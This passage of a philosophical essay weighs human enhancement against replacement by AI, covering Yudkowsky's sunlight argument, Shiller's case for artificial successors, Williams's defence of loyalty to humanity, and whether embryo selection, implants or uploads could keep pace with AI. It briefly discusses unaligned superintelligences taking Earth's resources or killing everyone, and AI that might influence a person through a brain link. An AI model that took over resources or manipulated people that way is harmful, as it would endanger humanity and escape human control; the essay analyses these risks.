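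Supporters of faster AI development often say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. People who believe in coexistence can say the same about posthumans. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, and at Earth's distance the Sun's light is spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres, so Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. If posthumans surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth, they would give up about one second's worth of sunlight every seventy years.

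Yudkowsky answered this argument in a 2024 series of posts, now published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.18, which is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could easily afford it, but he still wouldn't give you the money. He might pay $77 for an expensive cookie, but that depends almost entirely on whether he wants one and very little on his wealth.

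Perhaps humans could trade their work for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in six hours or fifteen buns in four, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But this only compares trading with not trading, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. After cars arrived, horses had no secure share of the transport business, and many were sent to the glue factory because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

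He also doesn't expect superintelligences to be content with a few gigawatts each. A company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might create hard-working servants to save itself effort.

Yudkowsky's argument supports Torres's third premise. Torres doesn't have to show that keeping people alive would take a lot of resources, because a being that cares nothing for them will not give up even one second of sunlight in seventy years. The argument also supports the second premise, since it shows that being able to do some work isn't enough to make people worth the resources they use. But it leaves the fourth premise open. Yudkowsky is answering people who think that a machine with no concern for humanity would spare it anyway, and he says explicitly that a superintelligence could keep humanity alive if it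 wanted to. People's bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Torres treats the fourth premise as obvious, asking why posthumanity would keep us if we were useless and in the way. Posthumans might keep us because some of us would be their parents, and people willingly look after relatives who will never work again. Former humans would already have such attachments, while engineers would have to build them into a machine deliberately. Transformation may therefore offer unenhanced people some protection that replacement by unaligned machines doesn't. An aligned machine could offer it too, if its makers had told it to care about those who refuse enhancement as well as those who want it.

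Yudkowsky's comparison also understates how much the small size of the sacrifice matters for beings who care a little. Someone who wouldn't give half her income to save a rare frog might happily give a penny. If posthumans had even a faint wish for humans to go on living as they like, they might well give up one second in seventy years for it. They would also lose almost nothing to more ruthless competitors by doing so.

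Posthumans who were once human might still lack concern for ordinary humans. The Europeans who took the Americas were as human as the people they took them from. Yudkowsky uses this example against the hope of peaceful trade, and it counts equally against trusting former humans. If Agar is right about transformative change, becoming posthuman might itself weaken the attachments that were supposed to protect everyone else. He lists tyranny of posthumans over humans among the dangers of enhancing only some people. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined humanity splitting in two, with one part staying human and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Blackford, who quotes him, worries that the two populations might not feel the spontaneous empathy that people now feel for one another.

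Sparing Earth would also mean giving up a far larger share of the available resources at the start. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies to a civilisation that already collects all the Sun's light. Before that, posthumans would depend on Earth's land, electricity and metals, and ordinary people would be using most of them. Coexistence would therefore be most dangerous at the beginning, when some of the posthumans would still have human brothers and sisters. Ordinary people would also have the most power then to bargain for laws that protect them.

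One commenter on the LessWrong post *on eating the sun* thinks such protection could last. If something even vaguely democratic survives, the commenter argues, most people will probably want to live on Earth in their own bodies, and many will want children, so humanity wouldn't dismantle the Sun. This requires ordinary people to keep their votes, and those votes to still count once uploads can copy themselves by the million. If every copy had a vote, the uploads could win control of Earth in a single election.

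Coexistence is therefore less implausible than Torres claims, but concern for ordinary humans would have to survive both enhancement and several generations of posthumans. Even then, coexistence might not last, because posthumans who respected people's choices would have to let people on Earth upgrade at any time, and some would do so in every generation. If enough of their children followed, Earth could run out of humans even while the gap left for it in the solar collectors was still open.

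## Whether it matters that the successors are human or like us

Suppose that one day no humans are left on Earth, that nobody died early, and that the machines around the Sun are conscious and happier than people ever were. Someone who objects to this future has to argue that it matters whether humans, or beings like them, still exist, since nobody was killed and the machines have feelings.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

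In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that it matters too little to justify keeping the species going. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
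3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if people spent them on artificial creatures.
5. So once such creatures are possible, people should bring about the extinction of the human race and leave the resources to them.

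Shiller's argument doesn't require anyone to be killed. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation could be much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their "artificial progeny". He wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, and leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse. The FAQ's objection that existing people are not disposable therefore doesn't apply to his argument.

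Shiller's argument depends mainly on the Future Beneficence Principle, which he derives from a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves a little if later generations would lose far more than we gain. Suppose we burn coal for another century because it is slightly cheaper. The policy will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off, yet most of us think we would have done something wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong is choosing a lower level of well-being for the future over a higher one. If so, he thinks we should also choose the higher level when doing so requires little sacrifice from us.

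Many people would resist that last step. They think it is wrong to create a wretched life but not wrong to leave a happy one uncreated, since nobody would exist to miss it. Shiller answers that nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm, so if benefits to future people counted for nothing, hardly any such policy would be permissible. This shows that benefits must be able to offset harms, but not that benefits alone give us a reason to create whoever would enjoy them, which his argument requires.

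Shiller also considers the transhumanist objection that people could improve themselves instead. He replies that human bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, so starting afresh will probably work better, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. That is a fair reply to someone who hopes for an ageless body, but uploaded people wouldn't need food. If uploading preserved them, they might use as little electricity as Shiller's artificial creatures, and they could edit out their own cruelty. He would then have to argue that the remaining difference in quality was large enough to justify giving up on them.

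Others object that struggle and imperfection make lives better. Shiller grants that they may, but points out that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations turned out to be good for them, even gambling problems or a tendency to fail in love. Human beings are very unlikely to have exactly the amount of suffering that is best for them already.

In a footnote, Shiller finds it about equally plausible that artificial creatures should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Some readers will take this as a sign that his argument went wrong at an earlier step. Shiller says his paper can also be read as a case against its own assumptions, and he challenges sceptics to say which one they reject.

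### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show what someone would have to believe to disagree with him. In it, 1,000 people live in a valley with a fixed supply of land and electricity. The valley can support a next generation of either 1,000 humans, each with a lifetime well-being of 50 units, or 3,000 artificial minds, each with 100. Having no human children or grandchildren would lower each present resident's well-being by 10 units. The rest of the residents' well-being would be the same either way, so the calculation can ignore it.

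If humans continue, the new generation enjoys 50,000 units and the residents avoid losing 10,000, for a total of 60,000. If machines replace them, the machines enjoy 300,000.

| Moral view | Humans continue | Machines replace them | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view: everyone's well-being counts equally | 60,000 | 300,000 | Replacement |
| Only effects on people who exist anyway count | 10,000 | 0 | Humans continue |
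| Partial view: human well-being counts double | 120,000 | 300,000 | Replacement |
| Partial view: human well-being counts tenfold | 600,000 | 300,000 | Humans continue |

Under the partial view, the answer changes when the weight on humans reaches 5, because five times 60,000 is 300,000. Because the residents' loss happens only once, it matters less over many generations, and the break-even weight rises towards 6.

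Counting only people who will exist whatever we choose gives the answer most of us would like, but for a weak reason. If the residents didn't care about having descendants, they would lose nothing if humanity ended, and the view would be indifferent to its end. If the machines also nursed them better in old age, the view would favour replacement. It also struggles to explain what is wrong with burning coal, since the people who would suffer in the hotter world would not exist if we chose differently. Shiller calls the opinion that we owe little to future generations extreme and says few people hold it.

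The partial view has a different problem. Suppose engineers redesign the artificial minds to need a tenth of the resources, so that the valley can support 30,000 of them. The break-even weight rises from 5 to 50. Someone who counted human well-being ten times as much as the machines' would now have to give the machines the valley, although nothing about the humans had changed. Whatever fixed weight she picks, good enough engineering will eventually raise the break-even point above it. And as long as her weight stays above the break-even point, she should give every acre to humans, which seems just as odd.

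People who love their families don't usually value a relative at a fixed number of strangers. A father wouldn't save his daughter over five strangers but give her up to save six. A more natural form of partiality would let humans keep a share of resources even if others could do more with it, and leave the rest to the machines. Similarly, a widow may stay in her house even though a family of six would get more use out of it.

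Shiller would concede a little of this, since he says people could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. But he doubts that a species has enough value in itself to justify keeping more. So the disagreement is partly about how large the human share should be.

### Loyalty to humanity

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended a special concern for human beings in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He begins by denying that the universe ranks its inhabitants. Many people once believed that God or the cosmos took a special interest in humanity. If no such cosmic point of view exists, human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They can still be important to us, and we are the ones asking the question. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first checking how rational or self-aware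 they are. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is a reason by itself, which we don't have to deduce from anything deeper.

Samuel's remark in Vox that value is always value to someone is a shorter version of Williams's argument. Both work well against anyone who believes that the cosmos itself would be better off with machines. They work less well against Shiller, whose case doesn't depend on that belief. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who side with nonhumans are also judging from a human point of view. Someone can care about happiness wherever it occurs without believing that it matters to the cosmos. Williams would accept this, but deny that such concern is better justified than loyalty to humans. His argument therefore shows that loyalty to humans is a legitimate starting point, but not that everyone has to start there.

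Williams thought that other animals raise only the question of how we should treat them, because they can't argue with us. To test his view, he imagined aliens who could. They are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to remove some of our peculiarities painlessly. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams then imagined that the aliens come to believe, on good evidence, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who accepts only impartial principles might have to agree, and would have to suspect that any reluctance she felt was prejudice. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" was then the only question left.

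Shiller's artificial creatures are in the position of Williams's aliens, except that they don't exist yet. Aliens who had already arrived would have interests that resistance might harm, but people who decide not to build their own replacements harm nobody. Their case is therefore easier than the one Williams worried about, though it becomes harder once the machines are running. Even then, Williams allows that two kinds of being too different to live together might avoid war by agreeing not to attack each other and living apart.

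One can also defend partiality without mentioning species. Hardly anyone would agree to have their sister sterilised so that a kinder and cleverer child could grow up next door. Someone who refuses doesn't have to believe that her sister's children would be better than other people's, and she expects the neighbours to favour their own family too. Because she doesn't claim that her relatives have more value from everyone's standpoint, showing that the replacements would be happier doesn't refute her.

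But if I may favour my family because it is mine, conscious machines may favour theirs for the same reason. The result then depends on who has more power, so anyone who relies on partiality has good reason to settle the terms between humans and machines before building machines that could dictate them.

Transhumanists may find the appeal to family more useful than Williams's own argument. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, observes that people who favour genetic enhancement tend to regard membership of *Homo sapiens* as morally irrelevant. Bostrom, for one, rejects speciesism. But a woman who had uploaded herself could still love her grandchildren, however biologists classified her or them.

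### The comparison with racism

Favouring someone because "she's human" looks uncomfortably like favouring someone because "he's white". Williams replies that racists have seldom relied on the bare fact of race. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. People who favour humans don't offer a false justification of that kind. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

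*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu objects that racists could have done without their excuses, and that racism would then have had the same structure as loyalty to humans. Grau thinks this objection misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. But Savulescu is right about what matters morally, since a racist who stopped making excuses would be no better for it.

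Williams also thought our relations with animals differ from racism because animals can't speak up for themselves, whereas oppressed people can and do. That distinction wouldn't apply to machines that could speak up for themselves. If a conscious machine asked for the vote, "you aren't human" would sound very much like the answers women and black people once received.

The teaching notes ask which group loyalties are acceptable, and why loyalty to humanity should need no justification. The answer partly depends on what the loyal person wants. Williams compares loyalty to humanity with a threatened group's attachment to its culture, citing the Basques. Such loyalty, like the wish for the Welsh language to survive, wrongs nobody unless the people who feel it also want to keep everyone else out of work.

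Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes and who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still consider them human. In his view, we care about the everyday idea of being one of us, which people had long before anyone knew about genes.

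This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it has a consequence that Williams's defenders may not have intended. If our silicon neighbours are human in the everyday sense, then uploads probably are too, and perhaps so are machines that grew up in human households and shared our jokes and quarrels. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to refuse Shiller's most alien creatures but a much weaker reason to refuse the most familiar ones. Moravec, who thought of intelligent machines as our children, might be satisfied with that.

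Singer would answer Williams's final question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing our species, but he would side with the judge if that really were the only way to prevent much greater misery. Savulescu concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", but adds that self-interest could still justify resistance. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

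Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and he accepts that on this view cleverer people have more of a right to live. This is a serious drawback, because any standard that ranked machines above humans would also rank humans against one another. He could avoid it by giving equal status to every being above some threshold of intelligence. Each machine would then count no more than a person, though there might be far more machines than people. Anyone who thinks a surgeon and a man with severe brain damage have the same right to life has some reason to prefer Williams's approach, on which being human is enough.

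### Descendants whose values drift

The economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians' list, argues instead that our descendants' values will drift whatever they are made of. A Viking who prized glory in battle would have been dismayed to learn that his descendants would be Danish accountants. If he had no right to prevent that, it isn't obvious why we have a right to insist that our descendants share our values, or why the same amount of drift should be tolerable in humans but not in machines.

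The Viking might still have been glad that the accountants were *his* descendants. People don't usually disown their grandchildren over politics or religion. Hanson's point is therefore strong against someone who wants the future to keep her values, but weaker against someone who wants it to include her family.

So far the human brain has limited how far values drift, which is why we can recognise even ancient Egyptian values. But transhumanists want to alter brains, which would remove that limit. After enough alterations, our descendants might have less in common with us than a machine trained on our books would. Hanson's argument is therefore most awkward for people who accept radical enhancement but reject replacement by machines because they want the future to be like them.

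They can answer that each generation would at least raise the next and have some influence over it. That has some value to the people involved, who might recognise their great-grandchildren as kindred spirits, but it can't guarantee anything about the year 10,000. Only a power that permanently fixed everybody's values could do that, and it would risk causing what Bostrom calls a crunch.

### Refusing both enhancement and replacement

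Some people want neither kind of successor. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"). In a passage quoted by LaPresse (2026), he writes of an "urgent duty to remain profoundly human", and of a humanity that "no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour". The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* places the encyclical within a recent trend of highlighting the dangers of both transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo doesn't oppose technology in general, but he wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means stopping it from dominating humanity and freeing it from monopolies.

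Leo and Williams would resist the same machines for nearly opposite reasons. Leo believes that God gave humanity its magnificence and revealed it fully in Christ. Williams cites the Incarnation as one of the old arguments for humanity's importance in the universe, which he thought was an illusion. Leo's belief gives him a reply to Shiller that Williams doesn't have. If human worth comes from God, it doesn't depend on how pleasant human lives are, so no amount of artificial happiness could make up for losing those lives. But this reply will persuade only people who share his faith.

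In Samuel's interpretation, this kind of humanism accepts technology that remedies problems such as disease, but not technology that augments the species. The distinction is hard to apply. A vaccine, for example, prevents disease by giving a healthy child a resistance she didn't have before. Samuel also points out that *Homo sapiens* has always been changing. Farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention.

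Shannon Vallor, whom Samuel quotes, calls the older formulation "the naive version of humanism". A humanist who stops tying human worth to a fixed list of traits can welcome some changes to people and still oppose replacing them. Such a humanist has to say which changes are acceptable, and Samuel concedes that classical humanism has no good answer. Samuel begins from a Jewish teaching that each of us should carry two slips of paper, one with the words "I am but dust and ashes" and the other with "The world was created for me". She thinks many people in AI have lost the second slip. The teaching is a good corrective to contempt for humanity, but it doesn't settle which enhancements, such as a memory implant, a person should accept.

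Transhumanists who oppose replacement could offer people like Leo the right to stay as they are. This would protect unenhanced Catholics, but it wouldn't settle the argument, because Leo describes remaining human as a duty that "we" have rather than a lifestyle that some people prefer.

### What surveys have and haven't measured

Samuel expects that the average person would find the successionists' answers repugnant. She is probably right, but she doesn't cite a poll, and the best-known survey of AI researchers didn't ask how they would feel about humans being replaced. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the research group AI Impacts asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human "extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half the respondents gave 5% or more.

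The wording would be a problem even for a poll about attitudes. It combines extinction with disempowerment, but someone might dread extinction and welcome a form of disempowerment in which wise machines governed and people prospered. A useful question would specify whether the machines were conscious, whether anyone died early and whether humans still existed. People who agreed that enhanced humans might one day outnumber ordinary ones could answer very differently about machines that had never been human.

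Some people also claim that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept being succeeded by AI. Without a known sample and survey question, such a figure is only anecdotal. The AI Impacts poll can't support it, because the 5% there is the estimated probability of a disaster, not the share of researchers who would accept one.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some indirect evidence about how often experts openly defend extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about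 how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of AI developers, and speakers often leave their values unstated. Across all the topics that Koçak and colleagues analysed, about 42% of the premises about what is desirable were implicit, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. A guest who expected AI to turn out well might also have been content for machines to replace us, but never had occasion to say so.

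## Whether human enhancement can keep pace with AI

People who hope to become posthuman need the technology to arrive while they still have some say over their future. If machines become far more capable than people first, the outcome will depend on whether those machines are aligned. Aligned machines could develop enhancements for anyone who wanted them, even if people had not kept pace, but unaligned machines might kill everyone. Anyone who doubts that engineers will solve alignment in time therefore has a reason to want enhancement early, and needs to know whether it could come early enough.

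### Vinge on amplifying human intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared two routes to greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most people expected it to come from an AI project, but he thought computer networks and closer links between people and computers might also produce it. He called this second route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems and engineers could build on them without first working out everything a mind does.

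Some of his suggestions were modest, like letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. Others were more alarming, such as placing a grid of electrodes in an animal embryo so that its brain would grow around them.

Vinge proposed pursuing amplification alongside AI research, which he said should not lose funding. He thought laws against AI would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. He had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but by the end of the essay he doubted it. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be more benign. That is possible, but evolution also gave people affection and pity, and a mind built from nothing would start without those too.

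His best imaginable outcome was still that humans would become "their own successors", with kind treatment for those who stayed as they were.

### Halting AI and raising human intelligence first

Yudkowsky and Soares share Vinge's hope but think governments could and should stop the race to superintelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they argue that alignment is probably solvable, but only by people who can tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Their errors did little harm to anyone else, whereas one error about superintelligence could kill everyone.

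AI companies hope AI systems will do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to succeed would also be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They would rather have cleverer people do the research. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they describe humans as "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest share everyone else's basic motives. They think researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice when they were fooling themselves, and might learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed.

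The evidence that clever people already share human values comes from people within the normal range of human intelligence, and some of them have done monstrous things. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

They say none of this can happen during a race to build AI. A large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. The two men also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to look for alternatives. They held much the same view before the book. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, both thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should pursue enhancement first,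 for example through uploading.

Reports of the January 2026 Humanity+ debate seem to conflict on Yudkowsky's view of human enhancement. Mindplex describes him as sceptical about people merging with AI or using it to enhance their minds. But Stellar Moments quotes him as having "some hope" for human augmentation. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could modify one of the group, watch what changed, and proceed carefully.

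The reports are consistent if his doubts are about the AI. When doctors enhance a woman's brain, her friends already know what she is like and can check after each step whether she still cares about them. Connecting her brain to an AI system adds a second mind whose aims nobody knows how to inspect. If that system would be dangerous by itself, connecting it to a person doesn't obviously make it safer, and may just give the system a way to influence her.

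### Embryo selection

Embryo selection is the one method of raising intelligence that companies already sell. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) might have five or ten embryos, and a genetic test can roughly predict which would score highest on intelligence tests as an adult. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* that choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points on average, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred nearly 19. They expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

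Such figures depend on how much a test's predictions vary among one couple's embryos. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. As *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, genetic variance among siblings is half that in the whole population. So if a test accounts for a share *r* of the population's variance in IQ, its predictions for the couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*r* ÷ 2). The best of ten embryos is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's average, so the expected gain is 1.54 times that number. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an *r* of one half.

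| Embryos to choose from | Test accounts for half the variation | For a third | For a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.4 | 8.4 |

Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used the genetics of 2016 and 2017, gives an upper limit of 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, close to the figure in the third column. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because some embryos don't lead to a birth and few couples have a hundred embryos. The interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* also discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

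Recent evidence mostly covers what companies offer, because children selected for intelligence are still too young to show the results. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) reports that the company Nucleus screens embryos for IQ and hundreds of health conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. The company's simulations of the health benefits have not been peer reviewed. Professional societies have warned that such screening isn't ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* tested scores for breast cancer risk rather than intelligence and found that the differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest.

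Modest gains could still produce more scientists. Among 100,000 children, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 10 points and left the spread unchanged, about 980 would. That would greatly help research, but these people would be about as clever as the most gifted people alive today, and Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who surpass Einstein.

Going further would take repeated selection or gene editing. In principle, technicians could grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's cells, make new embryos from them and select again, without waiting for a child to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five such rounds, each selecting one embryo in ten, could add up to 65 IQ points. No child has been born this way. Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can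 Reduce Disease*, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Every developed country bans or tightly restricts editing embryos that will become children.

A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* claims that the genetic variation already in the human population would be enough to produce a person with a predicted IQ of about 1,700, more than 100 standard deviations above the average. Geneticists estimate genes' effects by comparing ordinary people, and nobody knows whether thousands of small effects would keep adding up so far outside the range studied.

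Even a perfect embryo would need about 25 years to become a working scientist. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks there may be enough time. He spent seven years at MIRI, decided that neither he nor anyone else was clever enough to solve alignment, and then founded a project that advocates embryo editing. Mother Jones reports that he sees about a 20% chance that an AI will decide humans are in its way by 2050, when a child born in 2027 would be 23.

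### Brain implants

Implants work in adults, so they could enhance people without the wait for a new generation to grow up. In 1993 Vinge thought a link between brain and computer carrying even 100 bits a second would be very useful to people left unable to speak by a stroke. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, had reached about 8 bits a second by 2024 when moving a cursor, according to the company. He was still trying to beat the scores of Neuralink engineers who used a mouse. By January 2026 the company had enrolled 21 people in its trials.

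Other teams have decoded attempted speech. At Stanford in 2023, a woman whose motor neurone disease had made her speech unintelligible produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, decoded a man's attempted speech with up to 97% accuracy.

These results are wonderful for the patients, but they restore abilities most people already have. No implant has made a healthy person markedly better at thinking. A faster connection wouldn't necessarily do so either. A student who could download a quantum field theory textbook in a second would still have to understand it.

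Some people still want to speed up human enhancement. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy discusses accelerating brain-computer interfaces alongside AI. Kurzweil's forecast that brains will connect to the cloud by the late 2030s would require a different kind of device, since today's electrodes record from at most a few thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

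### Brain emulation

Uploads would be the fastest enhanced people if anyone could make them. Researchers could run them at high speed, copy the most capable ones and undo changes that went wrong. But by the end of 2025, the largest brain anyone had mapped completely was a fruit fly's. The FlyWire project's map, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons.

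Software traced most of the wiring in the fly's brain, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. So uploading depends on better AI, though not necessarily on the general AI that Yudkowsky fears.

A map of a brain also isn't a working mind. Researchers have used the fly's wiring to simulate its brain with very simple model neurons, and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in tasting sugar and extending the tongue to feed. Nobody has shown that the simulation has a fly's memories, or that it would behave like the particular fly whose brain was mapped. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a far larger simulation of a mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. They assembled it from data on many animals, so it isn't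 a copy of any one mouse.

Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986. Getting from the worm to a fly's brain took 38 years and about nine doublings in the number of neurons mapped. Getting from the fly to a human brain would take another nineteen doublings, or about 80 years at that pace. It could take much less time because scanning and tracing are quickly getting cheaper, or more time because preserving a person would require recording far more than which neurons connect.

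### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each published estimates that the task length was doubling about every four months.

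Nobody knows how to convert hours of work into IQ points, so this comparison can't show whether human enhancement or AI is ahead. But it does show a difference in timing, because the AI measure would have time to double 75 times in the 25 years an embryo takes to become a scientist.

But 75 doublings would take the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, from 16 hours to about five billion times the age of the universe, a meaningless figure. METR already considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The trend has also depended on companies buying more chips and electricity each year. If progress needed spending to double every year, a company that spent $100 billion this year would have to spend about $100 trillion in ten years' time, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. METR also mainly tests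 software tasks with clear goals, and a model that excelled at those might still have to wait years for the results of a medical trial.

The trend could also speed up for a while if AI systems did more of the research, so knowing that it will eventually end isn't enough to predict the next few years.

Enhancement would struggle to keep pace even if the trend ended soon. Going from 16 hours to a full working year takes only seven doublings, and reaching a forty-year career takes about twelve. Twelve doublings would take four years at four months each, or seven years at seven months each, the average over 2019 to 2025. After seven years, a child whose parents chose her as an embryo today would still be in primary school.

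Forecasts by people who follow AI closely also leave little time for human enhancement. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, expects that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continued, there might or might not be superintelligent AI researchers within a year. Either forecast could easily be a decade too early, but even then enhancement through embryos would come too late.

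### What cleverer people might do

Enhanced people could use their intelligence to build dangerous AI. Suppose that at the present rate of research, someone will build a superintelligence in 10 years, and solving alignment will take 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both kinds of work, superintelligence would take 5 years and alignment 20. Superintelligence would still come first, and everyone would have less time to prepare. In this example, enhancement would help only if it sped up alignment at least four times as much as other AI research, or if a halt stopped the other research.

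Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that sufficiently clever people would see the danger and refuse to build the AI. Some surely would, but many very clever people, like Kulveit's engineer, already know the arguments and work at AI companies anyway. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the competition between their employers. This is a good reason to put the halt first, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

They also suggest that a population with many more brilliant people would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence, because those people could cure diseases and make discoveries without it. That is plausible, provided the benefits came soon enough to satisfy aging voters.

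A girl whose parents chose her embryo in the hope that she would solve AI alignment might prefer another career, such as music. Critics often call such programmes eugenics, and Mother Jones reports that Elon Musk told people he avoided genetic optimisation because of "the Hitler problem". Bostrom warned against central planning, and a plan to breed researchers for a public purpose is closer to that than a couple's wish for a healthy baby is. The plan is easier to defend if it enhances adult volunteers.

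Yudkowsky and Soares list some possible ways to enhance adults, including editing genes in a living brain, but these are mostly speculative. The gene editing would have to reach billions of cells safely, and many of the genes that affect intelligence may have most of their effect while the brain is growing.

### The human share of a merged mind

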